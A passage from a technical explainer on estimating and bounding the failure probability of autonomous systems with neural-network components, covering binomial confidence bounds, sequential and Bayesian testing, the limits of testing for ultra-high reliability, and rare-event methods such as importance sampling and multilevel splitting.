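6. Estimate the failure probability as *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of failed runs and *n* the number of runs.
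7. State a confidence bound to go with the estimate.

### The exact bound

If the runs are independent and each fails with the same probability *p*, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(*k* failures) = C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The usual upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value *U* at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have only a small probability α:

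Σ C(*n*, *i*) *Uⁱ* (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, for *i* from 0 to *k*.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Any failure probability above *U* would have produced so few failures less than 5% of the time.

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains. This leaves the relation that Akella and colleagues use for worst margins, which is easy to solve by hand:

(1 − *U*)ⁿ = α, so *n* = ln α / ln(1 − *U*).

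For *U* = 0.001, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,994.2. So 2,995 clean runs support the claim "below 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence. For "below 1 in a million" the same formula gives 2,995,731 runs. In general, *n* clean runs support a bound of approximately 3/*n*.

A few failures do not rule out the claim, but they make it more expensive:

| Failed runs | Estimate from 2,995 runs | 95% upper bound from 2,995 runs | Runs needed to claim "below 1 in 1,000" |
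|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 7,752 |

The classical 95% confidence in the first row means that an aircraft that fails in more than 1 run in 1,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular aircraft fails less often than that. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, that probability also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test.

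The test can also fail aircraft that meet the requirement. An aircraft that fails in 1 run in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is still only 74%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to plan a test with more runs that allows some failures.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

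Extending a test after a failure makes the claimed confidence too high. Suppose a team plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and carries on to 4,742 runs, the table's figure for one failure, planning to claim the same bound if there is no second failure. The team now has two chances to pass. An aircraft that fails in exactly 1 run in 1,000 would pass at the first or second attempt with probability 7.6%, while the team claims 5%. If the team kept extending the test without limit, that aircraft would eventually pass.

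Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data from the start. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. The engineers choose a failure probability they would be happy with, say *p*₀ = 0.0002, and one they would not accept, say *p*₁ = 0.001. They then keep a running score of how much better the results fit *p*₀ than *p*₁:

- A clean run adds ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)], which is about 0.0008.
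- A failed run subtracts ln(*p*₁/*p*₀), which is about 1.61.

To keep the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the aircraft at about 5% each, testers accept it when the score reaches ln 19 (2.94) and reject it when the score falls to −2.94. With no failures, they accept it after 3,679 runs. Each failure adds about 2,000 clean runs to the number needed for acceptance, and two failures in the first 340 runs end the test in rejection.

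A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 9,150 runs and allows up to four failures. The sequential test takes roughly 6,000 runs on average if the aircraft's failure probability is *p*₀. The test of 2,995 clean runs is shorter than both, but it would reject that aircraft 45% of the time. A sequential test can take longer than its average, and much longer if the aircraft's failure probability lies between *p*₀ and *p*₁. It also gives a decision rather than a bound, and an ordinary bound computed afterwards as if *n* had been fixed in advance will be wrong.

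Statistical model checking applies this kind of sampling to a formal requirement. It checks each random run automatically against a temporal-logic formula, such as "always within 2 m", and applies a statistical test to the pass/fail results. A finite run must be enough to decide whether the formula holds. For example, no finite run could violate "the aircraft eventually reaches the hangar", because the formula sets no time limit. Ordinary model checking instead explores every state a formal model can reach, which is infeasible for an aircraft with a camera and a large neural network.

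Some tools instead estimate the probability to a stated precision, often using Hoeffding's inequality. For rare failures, the inequality requires far more runs than necessary. If no run fails, showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million runs, 500 times as many as with the exact bound.

### What the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis does give the probability that the aircraft is good enough, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over *p* chosen before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution because it makes the update simple. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) after *k* failures in *n* runs. The test then needs enough failure-free runs to reach 95% probability that *p* is below 0.001.

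| Prior | Probability that *p* < 0.001 before any run | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2% | about 1,920 |
| Beta(1, 1000) | 63% | 1,995 |
| Beta(1, 2000) | 86% | 995 |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways to express ignorance, but the uniform prior requires 50% more runs. It also isn't very neutral, since it gives a 50% chance that the aircraft fails in more than half of its runs. Using the Beta(1, 1000) prior is equivalent to using the uniform prior and adding 999 failure-free runs that nobody performed.

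The choice of prior matters much less once some runs have failed. With 30 failures in 30,000 runs, the upper limits from the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by less than 2%, but with no failures the Jeffreys limit is about 36% lower. Safety claims tend to rest on tests with few or no failures, where the prior has the most influence. Zhao and colleagues object that a full prior distribution contains far more detail than any engineer can justify, and that the excess can make the result dangerously optimistic.

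### Conservative Bayesian inference

Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

The main belief has the form "with probability θ, the failure probability is no higher than ε", where ε is the engineering goal. For a test without failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has just two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst value the belief allows for a system that meets its goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above the bound *p* that the assessor wants to claim. A bad system there is the hardest kind to catch, because it fails the requirement but has the best chance of surviving the test. The confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*, after *n* clean runs, is then at least

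θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For the taxiing aircraft, suppose the engineers aim for 1 failure in 10,000 runs and want to claim 1 in 1,000. If they are 90% confident beforehand that they met that goal, they need 830 runs without a failure to reach 95% confidence in the claim. They need 3,270 if they are 50% confident beforehand, and 5,710 if they are 10% confident.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The goal was for the cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim took 69 million miles without a fatality when prior confidence in the goal was 90%, and 476 million when it was 10%. The classical calculation gives 275 million.

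Only 69 million miles are needed because the assessor was already 90% sure of the claim before the driving began, and the driving only had to raise this to 95%. Most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argues that starting from a prior is reasonable because nobody would develop a car without ample precautions, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

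The method also becomes very strict after a failure. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one fatality, a uniform prior asks for 1.15 billion miles, as does the exact classical bound. The conservative method asks for 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues also assume a floor, that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and the worst prior now places all the supposedly good cars there. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so a single one counts heavily against the claim. (They print a much lower classical figure, 243 million miles. The numbers match a formula for showing that the cars beat the human rate of 10.9 deaths per billion miles, which is a weaker claim.)

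An assessor who tries to be conservative can still get optimistic results, because no single prior is worst for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a bound gives optimistic results if someone uses it to compute the expected failure rate, and the reverse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that missing detail in the data can cause a similar problem. They consider a monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. If a log records that the monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not how many were false alarms and how many were missed hazards, claims based on it can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

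### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 argue that tests cannot establish the reliability required of the most critical software. Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of 3/*n*, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

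Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. The faults that show up most often are found and repaired first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from repairs to one program and found that reaching the aviation target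 would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take some 340,000 years to appear.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report from 2016, made the argument famous for cars. They took American accident rates for 2013 as the benchmark and calculated how many miles a test fleet would have to drive:

| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
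|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes the developers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If they accept a 50% chance, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles, which is the figure on Neema's slides for DARPA. The closer the cars are to human performance, the more miles it takes to detect an improvement, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

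The table also shows that the argument rules out only some failure rates. Crashes are common enough that a large fleet can measure their rate in a reasonable time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a target of 1 failure in 1,000 taxi runs.

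### Does cheap simulation escape the argument?

Butler and Finelli note that their result depends on how long each test takes. Their expected test time is the time needed to test one mission divided by the failure probability. They calculate that a system receiving one input a day, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.32 years of testing to reach the aviation target. They dismiss this approach for flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second and leave little room for speeding up the tests.

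Renting many computers avoids most of that. If a simulated five-minute taxi takes five minutes to compute, 3 million runs need about 28 machine-years, or ten days on 1,000 machines. The same machines would need 28 years for 3 billion runs, though a faster simulator, a larger cluster, or sampling methods that concentrate on rare failures could reduce that time. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, the simulated total would already have exceeded the 8.8 billion miles in the table.

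It is not worth as much, because the simulator may be wrong. Suppose the engineers think there is a 5% chance that it omits some real condition, such as glare from wet paint, and that this condition would make the aircraft fail in 1 real run out of 10,000. Their failure probability for the real aircraft is then at least

0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005,

which is five times the target of 1 in a million. Three million clean simulated runs do nothing to reduce it, since the missing condition cannot occur in any of them. To get below the target, the engineers would have to bring their 5% doubt under 1%, and only evidence about the simulator can do that.

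Simulation therefore replaces the difficulty of collecting enough runs with the difficulty of establishing that the simulator can be trusted. This still helps with moderate failure-probability targets, where a modest doubt about the simulator does not outweigh the result. Zhao and colleagues give simulation a more limited role, which seems about right for extremely low targets. They use failure-free simulated runs to strengthen the prior confidence θ, then test that confidence in real operation.

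### Runs that are not independent draws from the profile

The binomial formula assumes that every run is an independent draw from the operational profile. A test suite can break this assumption without anyone noticing, and the resulting bound can be badly wrong even if the simulator is perfect and the arithmetic is correct.

The scenarios may come from the wrong distribution, like the earlier test set with too few dusk images. Suppose an aircraft fails in 1 of every 200 runs at dusk and never otherwise. If 2% of the test scenarios are at dusk, it has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. If it does, the engineers will claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but where half the taxiing happens at dusk, the aircraft fails in 1 of every 400 runs.

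The runs may also be near-copies of each other. Building a detailed scenario takes a lot of work, so a team might build 100 and make 30 slight variations of each by moving the starting position a few centimetres. This gives 3,000 runs, and if all are clean the formula gives a bound of 0.1%. But if success depends almost entirely on the light and the state of the runway, which the variations don't change, the team has made only about 100 independent observations, and the correct bound is close to 3%. An aircraft that fails in 2% of conditions would have a 13% chance of passing. An even simpler mistake is to start 1,000 machines with the same random seed, so that they all compute the same runs.

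Statistical methods can partly account for dependence between runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. This suits a machine that operates continuously, where failures may come in bursts. For a simulated suite, it is easier to remove the dependence by drawing every condition afresh for each run, or at least to count base scenarios instead of runs.

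### Reusing the suite after each repair

The other common mistake is to keep testing on the same scenarios while repairing the network. Suppose the first version fails in 0.2% of runs, from many separate causes, each very rare. On a suite of 2,995 scenarios, it will fail about six times. The developers study those six failures, add similar images to the training data, and retrain until every scenario passes. The formula then gives a failure probability "below 1 in 1,000".

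But if each repair fixed only the one rare cause behind it, the new version still fails in almost 0.2% of runs, and the claim is wrong. The 5% error rate no longer applies because the developers used the suite to decide what to fix. The repaired version would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing 2,995 fresh scenarios without a failure. Repairs often prevent failures in other scenarios too, so the real improvement may be much larger than in this example, but the developers can't measure it with the old suite.

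A repair can also reduce reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that the possible loss has no upper limit. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They wrote about conventional programs, in which a repair may change a few lines. Retraining a network can change every parameter, so there is even less reason to assume that its behaviour on all other inputs stayed the same.

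Using fresh scenarios after every repair removes the main problem, but repeated attempts still give an inadequate version more chances to pass. If 20 successive versions each fail in exactly 1 run in 1,000, and each is tested on its own fresh suite of 2,995 scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted error probability among the planned attempts corrects for this. With 20 attempts, each is allowed an error probability of only 0.25%, which requires 5,989 runs without a failure instead of 2,995. In simulation, this takes little extra effort. The old scenarios remain useful as regression tests, which check that earlier failures have not returned, but they no longer count towards the bound.

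If new scenarios are hard to produce, an assessor can keep one suite of 5,989 scenarios secret and use it for all 20 attempts, telling the developers only "pass" or "fail". The same calculation holds because the developers don't learn which scenarios failed. A safety team would find this hard to accept, since it would know that the aircraft had left its limits but be unable to investigate why.

Some credit from the old version can carry over to an update, but how much depends on the assessor's confidence that the update is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim made for it, and ask how far an updated version must drive. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more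 than twice what the original needed, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version and little of it carries over to the new one.

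## How can rare failures be estimated without millions of runs?

Plain sampling measures rare failures slowly because nearly every run ends safely. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. Three million runs without a failure are enough to show that a failure probability is below 1 in a million, but measuring a probability of that size to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. Rare-event methods make failures happen more often in the simulator, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

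### Searching for failures

Many testing tools provoke failures without correcting for it, because their purpose is to find examples. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any run that breaks the property (falsification), finding the most likely such run, and estimating the probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

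Falsification usually works by searching for runs with ever smaller safety margins. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, ran such a search on Baidu's Apollo driving software, using scenarios reconstructed from real crashes in China. Zhou reports that the search covered 96.83% of the crash scenarios. This figure measures how thoroughly the algorithm explored a chosen set of dangerous situations, so it can't be used to estimate how often Apollo would crash per mile.

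Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. At each time step the algorithm picks a disturbance and adds the logarithm of its probability to a score, and it subtracts a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Suppose that either one gust of four standard deviations or three gusts of two would push the taxiing aircraft past its 2 m limit. If gusts follow a normal distribution, the three smaller ones are about seven times as likely, so they score higher. This helps engineers, who would rather fix a plausible failure than a very unlikely one. But the probability of one failing run is only part of the system's failure probability, which adds up all the ways to fail.

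Most published demonstrations of these methods used simple academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a method that trains a generative model to produce failures. Both methods found failures where plain sampling found none. This is good evidence that they can find failures in commercial software, but it doesn't show how often those failures would occur on the road.

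If a search produces 200 failures in 1,000 runs, the 20% is the search's failure rate, not the system's. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), warns that probabilities may be misleading when testers accelerate testing. Search results can still help with estimation because they show where the failures are, but they must be weighted to give a probability.

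### Importance sampling

Suppose fog affects 1% of taxi operations at an airport, and engineers simulate fog in half their runs. Fog is then 50 times as common in the simulator as in use, so each failure in fog should count as 1/50 (0.02) of a failure. If 10 of 500 foggy runs fail and none of 500 clear runs do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.0002. This is the same as multiplying the 2% failure rate in fog by the 1% of operations that have fog.

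Importance sampling applies this correction to any distribution of conditions. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in the operational profile, *q*(*x*) their probability in the simulator, and *I*(*x*) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

Σ *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *I*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from *q*, in which each failure counts with weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). So engineers can draw *n* runs from *q*, add up the weights of the failures, and divide by *n*. The expected value of this estimate is the true failure probability, provided that *q* gives a nonzero probability to every condition that can occur in use and cause a failure.

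The choice of *q* determines how many runs this takes. Suppose a single disturbance, such as a sideways gust, follows a standard normal distribution, and the aircraft fails if the disturbance exceeds 4. The probability of failure is about 3.2 in 100,000. Estimating it with a 10% relative error by plain sampling would take about 3.2 million runs, including about 100 failures.

Now draw the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0. About half of the runs fail, and the weight is

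*w*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) / exp(−(*x* − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4*x*).

A failure at *x* = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at *x* = 5 as 0.000006, because a gust that strong is much rarer in use. The relative error after *n* runs is about √(4.5/*n*), so 450 runs are enough for a 10% error, 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

Corso and colleagues note that an ideal *q* would reduce the error to zero. It would draw only failures, each in proportion to its probability in use. Constructing it requires the failure probability the engineers are trying to find, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal *q*.

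### Half the true value, with a small error bar

Suppose a gust from the other side is just as dangerous, so the aircraft in the example also fails below −4. The true failure probability is now 6.3 in 100,000. If the engineers don't know about this second failure region and still centre their draws on 4, a draw below −4 is more than eight standard deviations from the centre and has a chance of about 6 in 10¹⁶. Their 450 runs will again give 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 10%. That estimate is half the true value, but the engineers can't tell this from their runs.

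In theory, the method still gives the right answer on average. A draw at −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion, which would compensate for all the runs that missed that side. But reducing the error to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. When the sampler misses one of the regions where failures occur, the true relative error grows exponentially as failures get rarer, but the error engineers calculate from their runs can still look reasonable. They warn that automatic methods for choosing the sampler carry the same risk.

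If the engineers know about both sides, they can draw half of the runs around 4 and half around −4, and about 450 runs in total are again enough. They can't do this for a failure region that nobody suspects.

Drawing some of the runs from the operational profile is a partial safeguard. If one run in ten comes from there, no weight can exceed 10. These plain runs also support an ordinary confidence bound that doesn't depend on where anybody expected failures. With 30,000 runs, 3,000 would be plain, and if none of them failed, the bound would be about 1 in 1,000. This would rule out a gross error, but not the factor of two in the example, where it would take about 300,000 total runs on average for one plain run to fall below −4.

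As a different safeguard, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound instead of the exact value. They train a classifier on a first batch of runs to mark out a region that contains every failure, then sample around the most likely points in each part of it. A poor classifier makes the region too large, so the bound is too high rather than too low. However, the guarantee depends on the assumption that, roughly, a larger disturbance never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for wind but much less so for a camera, since low sun might make the network fail at one angle and be harmless a few degrees lower.

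### Choosing the sampler automatically

Real runs contain thousands of random quantities, so engineers can rarely write down a good *q* by hand. The cross-entropy method instead improves *q* in rounds. Each round draws runs from the current *q*, takes the most dangerous 1% to 20%, and fits a new *q* to them using the weights. The rounds continue until the most dangerous runs are actual failures. According to Corso and colleagues, researchers have used this method on aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars.

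When each run is slow, engineers can also train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts from the conditions whether a run will fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, refit a surrogate repeatedly as they choose new runs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses one to help choose *q*. It is safer to use the surrogate only to choose where to sample, and to use the real simulator to determine which runs fail. The weights then correct the estimate if the surrogate puts too many runs in the wrong place, but not if it leaves a failure region almost unsampled.

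Long runs create a further problem because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every time step. A five-minute taxi with ten gusts a second contains 3,000 gusts. If the engineers shift each gust by only a tenth of its standard deviation, the weights of whole runs will typically differ by a factor of more than 200 in either direction, and a few runs will dominate the estimate. Engineers can reduce this problem by changing the distribution only at the few moments that matter.

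### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids having to write down *q*. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones, each a little closer to failure. For the taxiing aircraft, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the operational profile and record the largest offset from the centreline in each.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the largest offsets. Say these all exceeded 0.8 m, so the chance of exceeding 0.8 m is about 1 in 10.
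3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the 100.
4. Make small random changes to the conditions in each copy and simulate it again. Accept only changes that leave the offset above 0.8 m, by a rule that keeps common conditions more common than rare ones.
5. Repeat with the new set of 1,000 runs. The best-placed 100 might now exceed 1.2 m, then 1.5 m, then 1.8 m.
6. When the threshold reaches 2 m, count the failures and multiply the fractions together.

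If 320 of the final 1,000 runs exceed 2 m, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. For a 10% error, five stages of about 3,800 runs each would be enough if the runs in each stage were independent. In practice, the copies start out identical and can need many small changes, each requiring another simulation, before they differ enough.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies this method to automated driving and, as in the steps above, chooses each threshold by discarding a fixed fraction of the runs. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) instead makes each copy by keeping a surviving run up to the moment it first crosses the threshold and simulating the rest afresh. This preserves the history that led to the dangerous moment, but it needs a simulator that can restart from the middle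 of a run and enough randomness after that point for the copies to diverge.

Both versions need a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as its temporal-logic robustness. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the minimum time to collision, which is how close in time the car came to hitting another road user.

The measure has to rise before every kind of failure. The earlier network mistakes a strip of repaired tarmac for the centreline, and an aircraft can be centred until it reaches the strip, so its offset gives no warning. Splitting by offset would keep the runs with strong crosswinds and discard the calm ones, including those in which a slight change of light would have made the network misread the tarmac. The final estimate could be accurate for crosswind failures but omit the others. AI components seem especially likely to cause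 this problem because their errors can be sudden.

### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the crash rate of a self-driving car. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers, then trained a neural network to make the surrounding cars drive more dangerously.

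The network intervenes only at critical moments, when a separate formula indicates a possible crash within about a second. The formula picks one nearby vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The network then sets the probability that the vehicle carries it out, between 0.1% and 99.9%. Everything else follows the natural distribution, which keeps the weights manageable. "Dense" refers to the training, which uses only the critical moments and skips more than 99% of time steps. Without this selection, crashes were too rare for the network to learn from.

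Feng and colleagues counted how many tests it took to get a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% either side of the crash rate:

| Setting | Plain tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
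| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

In 234 million plain simulated runs of the 400 m highway, the crash rate was 1.58 in 10 million, compared with 3.21 in 1,000 in the accelerated runs before weighting. After weighting, the crash rates from the two methods agreed within the precision of the tests, both overall and for each type of crash.

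This is a much stronger check than a small error bar, but it rests on only about 37 crashes (1.58 per 10 million runs, over 234 million runs). The plain result is therefore uncertain by about 27% either way, and the comparison by type of crash divides those 37 among four types. The check could detect that the method was wrong by a factor of two, but not by 10%.

The figures for the real car have much less support. Nobody drove 25 million plain laps, so there was no plain track result to check them against. Feng and colleagues also simplified the models of the surrounding drivers in these tests to keep the number of laps down. The surrounding cars were virtual, and the test car received their positions by radio, so the tests covered its planning and control but not its ability to recognise other cars. The speed-ups in the table leave out the simulation needed to train the network, which ran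 on 500 processor cores. That extra computation matters less if developers reuse the network, and Feng and colleagues report that it also worked for a second car model without retraining.

When the network gathered its own training data, it underestimated the crash rate, because the data contained no crashes from manoeuvres the network never tried. The solution was to gather the data with a fixed policy that attempts a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

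A related weakness is that the network could not intervene in about 96% of the 400 m training runs, because they contained no critical moment. If a fault makes the car crash in ordinary traffic without the formula detecting any danger, the method does not make that crash more frequent. If such a crash happened once in a million runs, six times the measured crash rate, a test of 91,000 accelerated runs would have a 91% chance of missing it. The 234 million plain runs make such a fault unlikely in the car model tested, but they are little evidence about the next one.

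### Work since 2023

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that estimates crash rates in the same kind of natural traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors played no part. This is a weak test of rare-event estimation because the crashes were so frequent. At one crash every 240 miles, about 7,200 miles of plain simulation would measure the rate to within 30%.

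In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that independent testers use this approach before companies deploy self-driving cars widely. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study. A car would first take a competency test in set scenarios, similar to a human driving test. It would then drive in simulated traffic that importance sampling makes more dangerous, so that testers can estimate its crash rate. The testers would not need access to the car's software.

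Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as a reason to test basic competence as well as extreme cases. Samplers that concentrate on dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers may therefore not find the most common crashes any faster. The competency test might catch some of these crashes, but it gives pass/fail results rather than a crash rate.

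### What to check in a rare-event estimate

The effective sample size shows whether a few heavily weighted runs dominate the estimate. Over the failed runs, it is

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

The effective sample size equals the number of failures when their weights are equal, and is near 1 when one weight dominates. In the example with 450 draws around 4, about 225 runs fail and the effective sample size is about 82. Corso and colleagues treat large weights, or a small effective sample size, as signs of a badly chosen sampler. But a good value does not rule out missed failures. It would still be about 82 if the aircraft also failed below −4, because the calculation includes only failures that the sampler found.

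Checking an estimate against plain sampling can reveal a missed failure region, and it doesn't always require the full number of plain runs. In the two-sided example, 300,000 plain runs would produce about 19 failures, while the faulty estimate implies 9 or 10. If the faulty estimate were correct, an excess that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 300,000 is still too many runs, engineers can compare the methods on an easier limit. With the limit at 3 instead of 4, about 27 in 10,000 plain runs would fail, and a sampler that covered only one side would give an estimate of half as many. This comparison can still miss a failure that occurs only under extreme conditions.

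Engineers should also repeat the whole procedure, including any training of the sampler, from different random starts. They need to compare the failures as well as the estimates. If half of the repeats find only failures above 4 and the other half only failures below −4, the estimates will all agree on 3.2 in 100,000, which is half the true value. Listing the failures from each repeat would expose the mistake.

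Planted failures test whether the method can find a problem that its designers did not anticipate. Someone outside the team adds a fault to the simulated system, for example a swerve whenever the crosswind, sun angle and paint wear all fall within narrow ranges. The probability of that combination follows from the operational profile, so the team can check whether its estimate rises by the right amount. Some of the faults should give no warning in the measure of closeness. Even if the method finds 20 out of 20, the 95% upper bound on the share of such faults it would miss is about 14%, and real faults may be harder to find.

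## How does the accuracy of an AI component bear on the safety of the system?

Engineers want to know how good the camera network needs to be, because the network is the part they can retrain. They can't determine this from a failure probability for the whole aircraft. Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because two components with the same accuracy can pose very different risks.

Suppose a car's detector errs on 1% of frames, and three errors in a row cause a crash. If errors are independent, the chance that the detector gets a given three successive frames wrong is 0.01³, or 1 in a million. If instead the detector errs again on the next frame after 90% of its errors, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, which is 8,100 times higher.

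Both detectors would be 99% accurate on a shuffled set of test images, and each makes about 30 errors in the 3,000 frames of a five-minute drive at ten frames a second. The independent errors nearly always occur singly, and only about 0.3% of drives contain three in a row. The correlated errors occur in about three bursts per drive, averaging ten frames each, and about 91% of drives contain a burst long enough to cause a crash.

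If a single error were enough to cause a crash, the detector whose errors cluster in bursts would be safer, because it would create three dangerous moments per drive instead of 30.

### From cell error rates to an error rate in use

Dong and colleagues avoid most of the correlation by counting only the first frame in which each object comes into view. That leaves out how well the component tracks the object afterwards, how accurately it locates it and how promptly it reports it. These need measures of their own, which Dong and colleagues leave for future work. Their measure is the probability that the component misclassifies the next random input, and they calculate it in four steps:

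1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells, so small that every image in a cell has the same correct label.
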